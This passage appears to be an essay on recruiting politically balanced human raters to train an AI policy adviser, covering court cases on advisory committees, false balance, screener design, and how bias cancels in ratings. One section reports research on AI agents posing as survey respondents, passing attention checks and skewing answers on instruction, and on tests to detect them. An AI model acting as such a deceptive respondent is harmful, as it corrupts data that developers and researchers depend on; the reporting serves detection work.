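The most consequential recent case concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, most insurers must pay for the vaccine. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members and began appointing replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

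On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy* that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced. The government's lawyers later attached his ruling to their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026). Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, including two who had joined a few weeks earlier and whom he assumed to be qualified. He found no evidence of relevant expertise for another six, including a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon. He thought the remaining three had some relevant experience but not enough. One was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines shortly before his appointment.

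The medical groups had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's views. Murphy did not count the members for and against vaccines. He reasoned that people without expertise in vaccines don't represent any point of view within the expert community, so they can't contribute to balance. This threshold rule requires a person to have that expertise before her opinion counts towards the balance.

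Murphy avoided part of Silberman's difficulty by taking the threshold from the committee's own charter, which requires members to know about immunisation or to have expertise in using, studying or assessing vaccines. He also relied on how Kennedy had chosen the members. According to the Say Ahhh! Health Policy Blog's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), appointments used to take about two years and involve broad outreach to professional organisations, but the new process seems to have taken less than four months. The first new members arrived two days after the old ones left. This gives the developer of a rater pool a reason to write down the qualifications before looking at the candidates, because if she sets them afterwards, she can choose whichever test removes the people she disagrees with.

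Murphy's threshold will tend to exclude vaccine sceptics, even though it tests experience rather than opinion, because people who distrust vaccines seldom spend their careers giving or studying them. This is a small problem if the committee is asking whether a vaccine prevents a disease, but a larger one when the members must decide how far to leave the choice to parents, since expertise in vaccines doesn't settle how much weight a parent's wishes deserve.

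Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, including those of four members whose qualifications he had not faulted, because he considered the whole selection process tainted. The government appealed this part of the ruling. Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment is not a final decision that a court can review, since the committee's advice binds nobody until the CDC's director adopts it. They contend that, for the same reason, the medical groups' losses came from the director's decisions, not from the committee's membership. They also object that Murphy vetted the members himself without saying which legal standard he applied.

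Pincus, Aviki and White reply in *Brief of Public Health and Administrative Law Scholars as Amici Curiae* that the director can only approve or reject what the committee recommends. If so, an unbalanced committee can do harm even though someone else makes the final decision. Similarly, a city council may be free to ignore its AI adviser, but the people who rated the adviser's answers helped determine which options the council sees.

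The government also argued that Murphy should have blocked only as many appointments as necessary to restore the balance. To calculate that number, a court would have to know the right balance. If most members needed experience with vaccines, blocking four of the nine inadequately qualified members would be enough, because six of the remaining 11 would have it. Blocking six would raise the experienced share to two-thirds, and blocking all nine would raise it to 100%. The Act doesn't specify which of these is fair, so Silberman's question about proportions remains unanswered even when everyone agrees on who is qualified.

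The appeals court heard the case on October 6, 2026. The committee had not met since the March ruling, because too few members remained for it to make recommendations. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The judges could overturn the suspension on that ground without deciding whether the committee was balanced. No decision had been reported by early December.

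The Energy Department's Climate Working Group was more clearly one-sided. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers known for criticising mainstream climate science to write a report on the effects of greenhouse gases. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and the department dissolved the group. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act. One could defend such a group as a counterweight to earlier official reports that gave critics little space, but only if readers weigh the two together. An AI adviser trained on these five people's ratings alone would learn only the critics' side.

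### When equal time gives the wrong impression

Giving critics half the seats risks creating what researchers call false balance, where equal coverage of two positions makes a lopsided question look evenly contested. In 2004 Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers ran between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first.

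Experiments suggest that such coverage changes what readers believe. In a 2013 study, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read articles that gave claims for and against a supposed link between vaccines and autism, gave only one side, or covered an unrelated subject. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

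Derek Koehler found in 2016 that telling readers how many experts are on each side was not enough to remedy the problem. His participants saw the numbers of economists who agreed and disagreed with various policy statements, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the issues on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided, even though they had the same numbers.

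These experiments tested readers, not raters, but a balanced pool could create the same impression in two ways. If a developer announces that the raters split evenly over a memo, the public may conclude that informed people are evenly split, even though the developer chose the split. Training on the ratings could also teach the AI to write falsely balanced advice. Suppose experts largely agree that the charge would reduce traffic. Supporters give a memo that reports this agreement a 9 and opponents give it a 4, while both sides give a 7 to a memo that wrongly describes the experts as divided. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the misleading memo averages 7 and the accurate one 6.5. If 90% of the raters were supporters, like the economists, the accurate memo would average 8.5 and rank first.

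Experts can agree about the facts and still have no special authority over the decision. In 2012 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked a panel of leading economists whether more congestion charging, with the proceeds used to lower other taxes, would make citizens better off on average. Nearly all who gave an opinion agreed. But some people can lose even when the average rises. A resident may accept the economists' forecast and still oppose the charge because she thinks it unfair to night-shift cleaners, and the economists' agreement is not evidence that she is wrong about fairness.

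Experts may also share values that most people don't, as Norwegian social scientists do on immigration. If seats were assigned in proportion to the views within such a profession, they would reflect its politics as well as its knowledge. Edwards quoted a legislator who worried about this in 1972 and hoped the Act would keep the Department of Education's committees from consisting entirely of educators.

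A developer can therefore ask for separate ratings of the forecast and the recommendation. People who have shown that they understand traffic, chosen without regard to side, could judge whether the memo correctly predicts the charge's effects. Equal numbers of supporters and opponents who have all passed a basic test on how such charges work could then judge whether the recommendation follows from those effects. The two tasks will overlap, because a forecast that reports only the average journey time leaves out the cleaner, and a traffic expert may not notice the omission.

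## How are raters' prior views defined and measured?

A developer who wants equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the congestion charge has to find out which side each candidate is on. She usually does this with a screener, a questionnaire that sorts candidates into sides before recruitment. Choosing the questions is hard because two people may be on the same side by one measure and on opposite sides by another.

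### Two Democrats who disagree

A screener can cover a candidate's party, her general values, her position on the policy, the probability she assigns to a disputed fact, and her confidence in these views. Two Democrats who apply to rate the city's AI adviser might answer like this:

| What the developer asks about | A nurse who takes the bus | A plumber who drives a van |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrat | Democrat |
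| Most important aim for the city | Cleaner air | Protecting people on low wages |
| Should the city adopt the charge? | Yes | No |
| Probability that it would cut traffic by a tenth | 55% | 85% |
| Confidence in her or his position | Might change her mind | Certain |

In a pool balanced by party, the nurse and the plumber would be interchangeable, although the nurse wants the charge and the plumber doesn't. The plumber is more convinced than the nurse that the charge would work, but he opposes it because he thinks it would fall hardest on people who can't avoid driving.

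The developer should therefore ask raters for their views on whatever they will be scoring. If they are scoring a forecast that traffic will fall by a tenth, the plumber is the one who already agrees, and the sides should be people who think that outcome likely and people who think it unlikely. If they are scoring a recommendation to adopt the charge, the nurse is the one who already agrees, and the sides should be people who support the charge and people who oppose it. Party and general values are only substitutes for these views.

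Raters' confidence in their prior views affects how strongly those views influence their ratings. Two residents may both expect traffic to fall by 10%, but the first considers anything outside 8% to 12% implausible, while the second would accept anything from zero to 25%. A memo that predicts a 20% fall will seem mistaken to the first and reasonable to the second. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true may have read conflicting studies or may never have thought about the subject, and asking about confidence helps distinguish these cases.

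Policy positions and factual beliefs can be almost unrelated. Borjas and Breznau studied immigration researchers who had said whether they wanted immigration laws tightened or relaxed and, separately, whether they believed that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The correlation between the two answers was −0.08, so balancing these researchers on policy would have done almost nothing to balance them on the factual belief. However, about 92% of them gave one of two neighbouring answers to the factual question, which left little room for a correlation. Policy positions and factual beliefs may be more closely related among residents arguing about a local charge.

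### How well does party predict a view?

New York offers a direct test because Manhattan introduced a congestion charge in January 2025. In Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), Democrats wanted to keep the charge by 51% to 30%, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted to scrap it. In an earlier poll of New York City, which thirdavenue reported in *Manhattanites & Transit Riders Strongly Support NYC Congestion Pricing, New Poll Finds*, registered Democrats favoured the charge by only 49% to 41%, and registered Republicans opposed it by 92% to 6%.

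In the city, then, a developer could guess a Republican's view fairly reliably, but would do little better than chance with a Democrat. If she recruited 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats who resembled the people in that poll, her pool would contain about 27 supporters and 67 opponents. Views differed more by how people travelled than by party. 92% of drivers opposed the charge, while 66% of those who mainly reached the zone by public transport, bicycle or on foot supported it.

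General values don't predict specific views much better. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used a survey that asked Americans the same 13 policy questions in January and late February 2014. On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation in answers, where ideology means what one could predict from a person's views on other issues using a single left–right scale. Stable views specific to the issue accounted for 42%, and changes between the two surveys for 45%. Ideology therefore explains only about a quarter of the stable variation. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on repeated surveys in Britain, also finds that people often combine policy opinions in ways that don't follow ideology.

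A second ideological scale raised the average predictable share from 14% to 24%, but the share differed greatly between people. With a single scale, ideology explained 23% of the variation among people who knew a lot about politics, 12% among those who knew little, and 55% among state legislators, who answered some of the same questions. Developers who follow politics closely may overestimate how well a rater's party predicts their views, because the politicians they read about are far more consistent than the public.

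Researchers still sort people by party, partly because the question is short and familiar. Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, recruited 201 people to judge whether YouTube comments expressed regret about being vaccinated. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each comment, and the majority decided. This prevents any party from dominating, but a panel could still consist entirely of people who trust vaccines, or of people who don't.

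### Writing the questions

Siena's interviewers told voters that Governor Hochul considered the charge a success and that President Trump called it "nothing more than an unfair tax on working commuters", then asked whether the charge should remain. A voter who dislikes Trump has a reason to say yes regardless of her views on traffic. The question therefore partly measures party and may exaggerate how well party predicts opinions of the charge itself.

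A better question names no politician and specifies the charge: "Should the city charge drivers $10 to enter the centre on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and spend the money on buses?" Without these details, two people who would both accept $5 and reject $20 could end up on opposite sides because they imagined different prices. A question about the disputed fact should be just as specific. Candidates may define "work" differently if asked "Will the charge work?", so it is better to ask them for the probability that at least 10% fewer vehicles will enter the centre within a year.

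The answer options can also be specific policies. In the survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, existing policy was in the middle, with more extreme changes towards either end. Such options reduce the error that arises when one person's "strongly agree" means the same as another's "agree". For the charge, the options could range from banning private cars in the centre to abolishing parking fees there, with no change in the middle.

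The developer should also hide the question that matters among others, about schools or parks for instance, so that candidates can't work out which answer will get them recruited. Mixing in extra items can also catch people who aren't reading. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a study of how people judge political sources, asked participants for their priors on sliders and included three similar-looking items that told them to set the slider to 20.

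### Cut-offs and moderates

Once candidates have answered on a scale, whoever builds the pool has to decide which answers count as each side. Borjas and Breznau used a scale from 0, for much stricter immigration laws, to 6, for much looser ones. They classed researchers who chose 1 or 2 as anti-immigration (nobody chose 0), those who chose 5 or 6 as pro-immigration, and the rest as moderate.

So few researchers were anti-immigration that the two sides needed different rules for classifying teams. A team generally counted as anti-immigration if it had one such member, but as pro-immigration only if more than half its members were. These rules still produced only nine anti-immigration teams, compared with 31 pro-immigration ones. Across the statistical models they submitted, the anti-immigration teams averaged 2.4, just below the midpoint of 3, and the pro-immigration teams averaged 5.4. A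 rater pool built this way would set mild opponents against strong supporters. Putting both cut-offs at the same distance from the midpoint avoids this but requires a smaller pool or a longer search.

The direction of a person's view is easier to measure than its strength. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged all the answers on each side of existing policy, the share of variation explained by ideology rose from 14% to 20%, and the whole increase came from the share that had been unstable. People were more consistent about which way they wanted policy to move than about how far. This supports assigning raters to sides by direction and treating measures of strength as rough.

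People with views near the middle can still be put on the wrong side. The developer can reduce these errors by asking about the charge twice, in different words, and accepting only candidates whose answers agree. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being on the wrong side, about 1.2% of the people accepted will have the wrong label, instead of 10%, and the developer will reject 18% of candidates. The real improvement will be smaller, because someone who misunderstands the charge once will probably misunderstand it again.

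In Siena's poll, 13% of voters placed themselves in the middle and another 6% had no opinion. A study that leaves these voters out has clearer sides but excludes nearly a fifth of voters. Asking which way they lean keeps them in the pool, but their labels will be the least reliable. A study could also recruit moderates as a separate group and report their ratings alongside those of the two sides.

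Independents are a poor substitute for moderates, because "independent" describes a person's relationship with the parties rather than their view on the policy. More independents in Siena's poll wanted to scrap the charge than to keep it. In panels like those Stanley and colleagues used, an independent with the deciding vote when a Democrat and a Republican disagreed about a memo would be more likely to oppose the charge than to support it.

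### Matching the sides

Two sides with equal numbers can still differ in other ways. In Borjas and Breznau's study, the pro-immigration teams scored about half a standard deviation higher on statistical skill than the anti-immigration teams. If supporters of the charge had a similar advantage over opponents and found more mistakes in a memo, the developer couldn't tell whether they found more because of their views or their skill.

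A gap in knowledge between the two sides also makes the labels less accurate for the less informed side. In Lauderdale and colleagues' study, unstable answers accounted for 51% of the variation among the less politically knowledgeable respondents and 38% among the more knowledgeable. The less informed side will therefore tend to contain more people who would have answered differently on another day.

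The developer can quiz candidates on how congestion charges work, ask how strongly they hold their position, and then recruit pairs of one supporter and one opponent with similar quiz scores and strength of opinion. This pairing requires screening many candidates. Even without it, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find 34 judges for each side in their study of how people with opposing beliefs judge AI advisers.

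Matching on strength of conviction can also leave the sides uneven because extreme scores are partly due to chance and tend to move back towards the average when people answer again. Suppose the average candidate scores +1 on a scale from −5 (total opposition) to +5 (total support), and the developer recruits supporters who scored +4 and opponents who scored −4. If answers about the charge are as unstable as those in Lauderdale and colleagues' survey, only about 55% of each person's distance from the average will last. The supporters' lasting views will then average about +2.7 and the opponents' about −1.8, so the supporters will hold stronger views than the opponents. Averaging each person's scores from two screeners taken some weeks apart would reduce the problem.

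### How long before the task?

A rater who has just said she opposes the charge may feel she ought to mark the memo accordingly. Asking her some time earlier makes this less likely, but her answer may be out of date if the developer waits too long. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reports that support among Democrats across New York State rose from 40% in December 2024 to 49% in March 2025, while opposition was 42% both times. The charge started between those dates, so a screener from before the launch would have misclassified some of these Democrats by spring.

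Lauderdale and colleagues found that people's answers were unstable over about seven weeks, but this doesn't show that waiting that long is harmful. Much of the instability may come from careless or arbitrary answers, which would appear even after a single day. With only two surveys, they couldn't separate such answers from real changes of mind, but they found very little sign that people had moved consistently to the left or right. A gap of a week or two therefore seems reasonable unless the policy is in the news.

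Some people also drop out during the wait. Of the 1,137 who answered in January, 513 answered again in February, and those who returned knew slightly more about politics. At that return rate, a developer who wants 50 raters on each side would have to screen about 111 people per side, and more for a side whose members are less likely to come back.

### People who lie to qualify

Raters usually get paid, so a candidate who suspects that the developer is short of opponents has a reason to claim to be one. Natalia Pinzón, who has studied fraud in online surveys, told Retraction Watch that people have incentives to take part even when they don't meet the criteria (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* warns that one person can pose as several valid respondents, and suggests combining different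 recruitment methods. For the charge, a developer might recruit some candidates from an online panel and others from residents' associations and drivers' groups.

Wrong labels, whether they come from lies or misunderstanding, matter most when one group has more of them than the other. Suppose 5 of the 50 people labelled as supporters of the charge really oppose it, and 15 of the 50 labelled as opponents really support it. The developer believes her pool is evenly split, but it contains 60 supporters and 40 opponents. If everyone adds one point to advice they agree with and takes one point off advice they dislike, a memo for the charge will average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points too high and a memo against it 0.2 points too low, which gives the memo for the charge an undeserved advantage of 0.4 points.

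The tilt is the size of the prior-agreement effect multiplied by the difference between the two error rates, here 1 × (0.3 − 0.1). Fifteen wrong labels on each side would not have changed the average, but they would still have hidden much of the effect, because each labelled group would have included people with the opposite bias. In the uneven example, the labelled supporters add 0.8 points on average and the labelled opponents subtract 0.4, so supporters appear twice as biased as opponents although everyone is equally biased.

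Even an unbiased screener can produce errors this uneven. Suppose 200 of 300 candidates support the charge, 100 oppose it, and the screener misclassifies 18% of each group. The list of opponents will contain 82 real opponents and 36 supporters, so about 31% of it is wrong. The list of supporters will contain 164 real supporters and 18 opponents, so about 10% of it is wrong. The list for the less common view has a larger share of false labels, so the developer should check its members more carefully.

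### When the rater is a chatbot

Some candidates may be AI agents posing as people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys as a person with a given age, income, education and party. It stores its earlier answers, types at a human pace and makes spelling mistakes that suit its assigned education level. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, it made ten errors, a pass rate of 99.8%.

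In another experiment, Westwood instructed the agent to favour one party in its answers but still report its assigned party accurately. The mix of declared parties barely changed, but the share choosing the Republican candidate for president went from 38.3% to 97.3% under the pro-Republican instruction and to 1% under the pro-Democratic one. A pool that contained such agents would look balanced by party while its ratings all leaned one way. Asking about the charge directly wouldn't help if the agent were also instructed to pose as an opponent.

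Very few agents would be enough to reverse a ranking. In the example with two competing memos, the memo for the charge deserves 6 and the one against it deserves 7. A pool of 50 supporters and 50 opponents ranks them correctly, even though each rater shifts both marks by two points in favor of their own side. If eight of the opponents are agents that give 10 to the memo for the charge and 1 to the other, the weaker memo wins by 6.48 to 6.36.

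Critics replied that Westwood had shown such an agent could work, not that it was common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, pointed out that filling in one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a panel that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also complained that he had withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it. Prolific funded a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders couldn't verify this because Prolific hadn't released its detection tool.

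The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that caught agents without catching many people. These included checks for unnatural typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people. Ordinary attention checks were not among them. At least one of the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged online may have been people who pasted in their answers.

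One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, evaded the four it attempted. Zhang and colleagues didn't consider it much of a threat, because each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. That reasoning applies less well to AI advice, because rating long memos may pay more than $6.23, and a company or campaign that wants an AI adviser to favour its policy would be willing to lose money on the ratings.

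Real people who consult chatbots are a separate problem that these tests may miss. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys (2026)* cites a finding that 34% of participants on a large platform admitted to using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with such a question. If supporters and opponents of the charge both ask a chatbot what to think of the memo, their ratings will converge, and the developer may mistake the chatbot's opinion for agreement between the two sides.

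### Letting the two sides choose

Sometimes an organiser can't question candidates about their priors, or doesn't trust their answers, but organisations on each side know where the candidates stand. Cohen and colleagues designed the Quantile mechanism for this situation. One side's representative divides the candidates into groups, and the other side's representative picks one person from each group, much as two children share a cake by having one cut and the other choose.

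Suppose nine candidates for three seats are ranked from the strongest opponent of the charge (1) to its strongest supporter (9). If one side's representative divided them into three equal groups and the other side's picked one from each, the procedure would favour the picker. If the supporters' representative divides them into 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, the opponents' representative will pick 1, 4 and 7. If they swap roles, the supporters' representative will pick 3, 6 and 9.

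The Quantile mechanism removes this advantage by making one group smaller. The divider must form one group of two and two groups of three, and leave one candidate out. When the supporters' representative divides, she knows that her opponent will pick the lowest-ranked person in every group. She therefore puts 8 and 9 in the small group, so that only one strong supporter goes unpicked there, then groups 5, 6 and 7 together and 2, 3 and 4 together, and leaves out 1. Her opponent picks 8, 5 and 2. If the opponents' representative divides instead, he puts 1 and 2 in the small group, then groups 3, 4 and 5 together and 6, 7 and 8 together, and leaves out 9. The supporters' representative then picks 2, 5 and 8, so the same three people get the seats.

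If there are *k* seats and (2*m* + 1)*k* candidates, the divider forms one group of *m* + 1 people and *k* − 1 groups of 2*m* + 1, and leaves *m* people out. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other choice of *k* people matches the distribution of the candidates as closely, on three standard measures. One of these is the largest difference, at any rank, between the share of chosen people up to that rank and the share of all candidates up to it. With nine candidates, this difference is one-ninth if those ranked 2, 5 and 8 are chosen, and two-ninths if those ranked 1, 4 and 7 are. In their simulations, 12 people chosen from 972 in this way were about as representative as a random sample of 259.

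The proof assumes that both representatives know the full ranking and want opposite things. This is plausible for local politicians or academics with published opinions, but not for strangers on an online panel. If their preferences aren't completely opposed, each representative does at least as well, by her own ranking, as she would against a complete opponent. If only one of them knows the ranking, she can divide the candidates into equal groups and the organiser can draw one person from each at random. The expected average of the chosen group is then the same however she divides them.

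The procedure produces a representative pool, which may not be counterbalanced. If candidates 1 and 2 oppose the charge and the other seven support it, the seats go to one opponent and two supporters. If 12 candidates divide evenly and there are four seats, the procedure picks candidates 2, 5, 8 and 11, two from each side. Cohen and colleagues also show that the organiser can select any set of ranks by changing the group sizes and, if necessary, letting groups overlap. But to get equal sides from an uneven list, the organiser would need to know the rank at which opposition turns into support.

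## Does balancing cancel bias or only average it?

When two supporters gave the memo for the charge an 8 and two opponents gave it a 4, the average was the 6 it deserved, because the supporters overrated it by as much as the opponents underrated it. A general formula for a rating shows which errors cancel when the two sides are equal in number and which remain.

In the formula, *q* is the quality of the advice, meaning the mark it deserves on its merits, and *c* is the bias that both sides share. Noise is whatever varies between raters for no systematic reason, such as tiredness. The prior-agreement effect is *b*₊ for supporters of the charge and *b*₋ for opponents. For the memo that recommends the charge:

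- a supporter's rating = *q* + *c* + *b*₊ + noise
- an opponent's rating = *q* + *c* − *b*₋ + noise

Psychologists already use most of this formula. Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the truth (*q*) plus a random error (noise) plus a constant bias (*c*). The formula here adds only a bias that pushes the two sides in opposite directions.

### What disappears and what remains

With equal numbers on each side, and enough raters for the noise to average out, the memo's average rating is

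*q* + *c* + (*b*₊ − *b*₋)/2.

If the two effects are equal, the last term is zero and the bias is gone. If supporters add 3 points and opponents subtract 1, the last term is 1. This is the same as supporters adding 2 points and opponents subtracting 2, with both groups' ratings then raised by 1. Balancing cancels the 2-point effects completely but leaves the 1-point increase in the average.

The memo against the charge gets the opposite error. Opponents add *b*₋ to it and supporters subtract *b*₊, so its average is *q* + *c* − (*b*₊ − *b*₋)/2. The gap between the two memos' averages is therefore wrong by the full difference between the effects, *b*₊ − *b*₋. In the running example, the memos for and against the charge deserve 6 and 7. If *b*₊ is 3 and *b*₋ is 1, they average 7 and 6, so the balanced pool ranks them in the wrong order.

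Shared bias remains in both memos' average ratings, but it cancels when they are compared if it is the same for both memos. Raters who are generous to everything therefore don't distort the ranking, but raters who overrate confident prose give the more confidently written memo an unfair advantage.

The formula assumes that each rater rewards agreement as much as she punishes disagreement. Suppose instead that every rater adds 1 point to advice she agrees with and subtracts 3 from advice she disagrees with. Both memos then lose a point on average, to 5 and 6, and their order doesn't change. But a third memo that takes no position, and deserves 5.5, keeps its score and now ranks above the memo for the charge. A developer who trained on these ratings would teach the adviser to avoid recommendations, even though the two sides were equally biased.

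The ends of the scale cause a similar problem. If a memo for the charge deserves 9 out of 10 and both effects are 2 points, opponents give it 7 but supporters can only give it 10, so it averages 8.5. A memo that deserves 10 gets 8 from opponents and 10 from supporters, so it averages 9. The 1-point difference between the memos shrinks to half a point in the averages.

### How much better is balance than luck?

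In a city that divides evenly over the charge, a developer could draw raters at random instead of screening them for their views. Suppose prior agreement leads each supporter to rate the memo one point higher and prior disagreement leads each opponent to rate it one point lower. A random pool of ten contains exactly five of each only about a quarter of the time. Six supporters and four opponents raise the average by 0.2 points, and seven and three raise it by 0.4.

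The standard deviation measures the typical size of this tilt. One rater's contribution is either +1 or −1, which has a standard deviation of 1, so the average of ten independent contributions has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32 points. Balancing reduces this to zero.

The tilt helps one memo and hurts the other, so it changes the gap between them by twice as much as it changes either memo's score. With the two-point effects of the running example, the weaker memo wins whenever supporters take seven or more of the ten seats, which happens in 17% of random draws.

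The advantage of balancing shrinks as the pool grows, because the standard deviation of a random pool's tilt falls to 0.1 with 100 raters and 0.03 with 1,000. Balancing also matters less when individual ratings are noisy. If each rating has a noise of 2 points, the average of ten has a noise of 0.63 whether or not the pool is balanced, and random tilt raises the total only to 0.71. A random pool of 12 or 13 would be about as precise as a balanced pool of ten, and the extra raters might cost less than a screener. If the prior-agreement effect were also 2 points, the random pool would need 20 raters.

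So on a scoring task in an evenly divided city, a balanced pool is modestly better than a random one. Balancing matters much more where the population leans to one side. With 70% support for the charge, a one-point effect shifts the average of a random pool by 0.4 points, however large the pool is.

### When raters choose between two memos

Training usually relies on choices rather than marks, and balancing cancels bias less completely in choices. Here *q* now stands for memo A's advantage in quality over memo B, and both *q* and *b* are measured on the same scale as the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. If A recommends the charge and B opposes it, a supporter chooses A with probability σ(*q* + *b*) and an opponent with probability σ(*q* − *b*), where σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve used in that formula.

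In the table, memo A is better by *q* = 0.5, and both sides become steadily more biased. The last two columns give the number of choices, each from a different rater, needed to distinguish A's expected lead from an even split at the 95% level.

| Effect *b* on each side | Supporters choosing A | Opponents choosing A | Balanced share for A | Choices needed, balanced pool | Choices needed, random pool |
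|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 78 | 97 |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 148 | 334 |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 350 | 1,769 |

When the effects are equal, the better memo always keeps a majority, but the majority shrinks as the effects grow. At *b* = 3, supporters would choose A 95% of the time and opponents 5% of the time even if the memos were equally good. Most raters have already made up their minds, so the curve is nearly flat at both points, and A's extra quality raises these shares only to 97% and 8%.

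The number of choices needed is 1.96² × *V* / (share − 0.5)², where share − 0.5 is A's lead and *V* is the variance of a single choice. For a rater who chooses A with probability *p*, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and *V* is its average over the two sides. With no bias, *V* is 0.235 and A's lead is 0.122, so 60 choices are needed. At *b* = 3, *V* falls to 0.049 because partisans are predictable. But the lead falls to 0.023, and its square falls much faster than *V*, so the number needed rises to about 350. At these sizes, a developer has an even chance of detecting the lead. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many choices, about 120 and 710.

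A random pool does far worse because chance variation in its mix of raters adds to the uncertainty. At *b* = 3, it needs five times as many choices as a balanced pool, even though the population is evenly split. Balancing therefore helps much more when strongly partisan raters choose than when mildly partisan raters score.

A reward model trained on the pooled choices would also understate A's advantage. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A an advantage of only 0.09 when fitted to the pooled 52.3% share, but the real advantage is 0.5. When fitted to each side separately, the formula gives +3.5 for supporters and −2.5 for opponents, which average to exactly 0.5. A developer can therefore recover the real advantage, but only if they record which side each choice came from.

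Unequal effects can reverse the result. Suppose supporters' effect is 3, opponents' is 1, and A is now the worse memo, with *q* = −0.5. Unbiased raters would choose A 38% of the time. Supporters choose it with probability σ(2.5), or 92%, and opponents with probability σ(−1.5), or 18%, so the balanced pool prefers the worse memo by 55% to 45%. The pool would still prefer A until *q* fell below −1, because the leftover bias is again (3 − 1)/2 = 1. At *q* = −1, unbiased raters would choose A only 27% of the time.

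The same 92% and 18% appear in the table row where both effects are 2 and A is better by 0.5. Even if the developer analyzes each side separately, she therefore can't determine whether A is the better memo judged by equally biased people or the worse one judged by unequally biased people, however much data she collects on this pair.

### Bracketing the truth

A counterbalanced pool is meant to produce what *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls bracketing, in which one judge's estimate is too high and another's is too low. The average of the two estimates must then be closer to the truth than the estimates themselves are on average.

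Two raters can bracket the right mark even when their biases are unequal. If a supporter gives 8 and an opponent gives 3 to a memo that deserves 6, they miss by 2 and 3 points, or 2.5 on average, while their averaged mark of 5.5 misses by 0.5. In several experiments, Larrick and Soll found that participants often expected the average of two estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge, although they made this mistake less often when bracketing was more frequent or easier to see.

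A bias that both sides share can keep their marks from bracketing the truth. Suppose a memo for the charge deserves 5, but everyone overrates it by 3 because it is long and fluent. Because of their prior views, supporters add another 2 and opponents subtract 2, so supporters give it 10 and opponents 6, both too high. They miss by 5 and 1, an average of 3. The averaged mark of 8 also misses by 3, so averaging gains nothing, and the opponents' mark alone would have been closer. In the model, the two sides bracket the truth only if an upward shared bias is smaller than *b*₋, the amount opponents subtract.

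In *Leveraging Diversity*, Scott Page, who studies diversity in groups at the University of Michigan, uses a related result that he calls the diversity prediction theorem. Under this theorem, the squared error of a crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the crowd's average. His example is the statistician Francis Galton's contest to guess the weight of an ox. The members' average squared error was 2,956.0, a typical miss of about 54 pounds. Their diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6 and its average was within a pound of the true weight.

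Four pools of raters show how the theorem applies to the memos:

| Ratings | Mark deserved | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8, 8, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 1, 1 | 6 | 14.5 | 12.25 | 2.25 |
| 10, 10, 6, 6 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The first two pools contain equally inaccurate people, so the balanced one has a more accurate average only because it is more diverse. In the third, opponents have become more hostile. Diversity has tripled, but individual error has risen by more, so the average is less accurate than in the second pool. Maximising disagreement therefore does not necessarily improve the average, because the theorem's two terms, individual error and diversity, move together. In the fourth pool, the shared bias of 3 leaves a squared error of 9.

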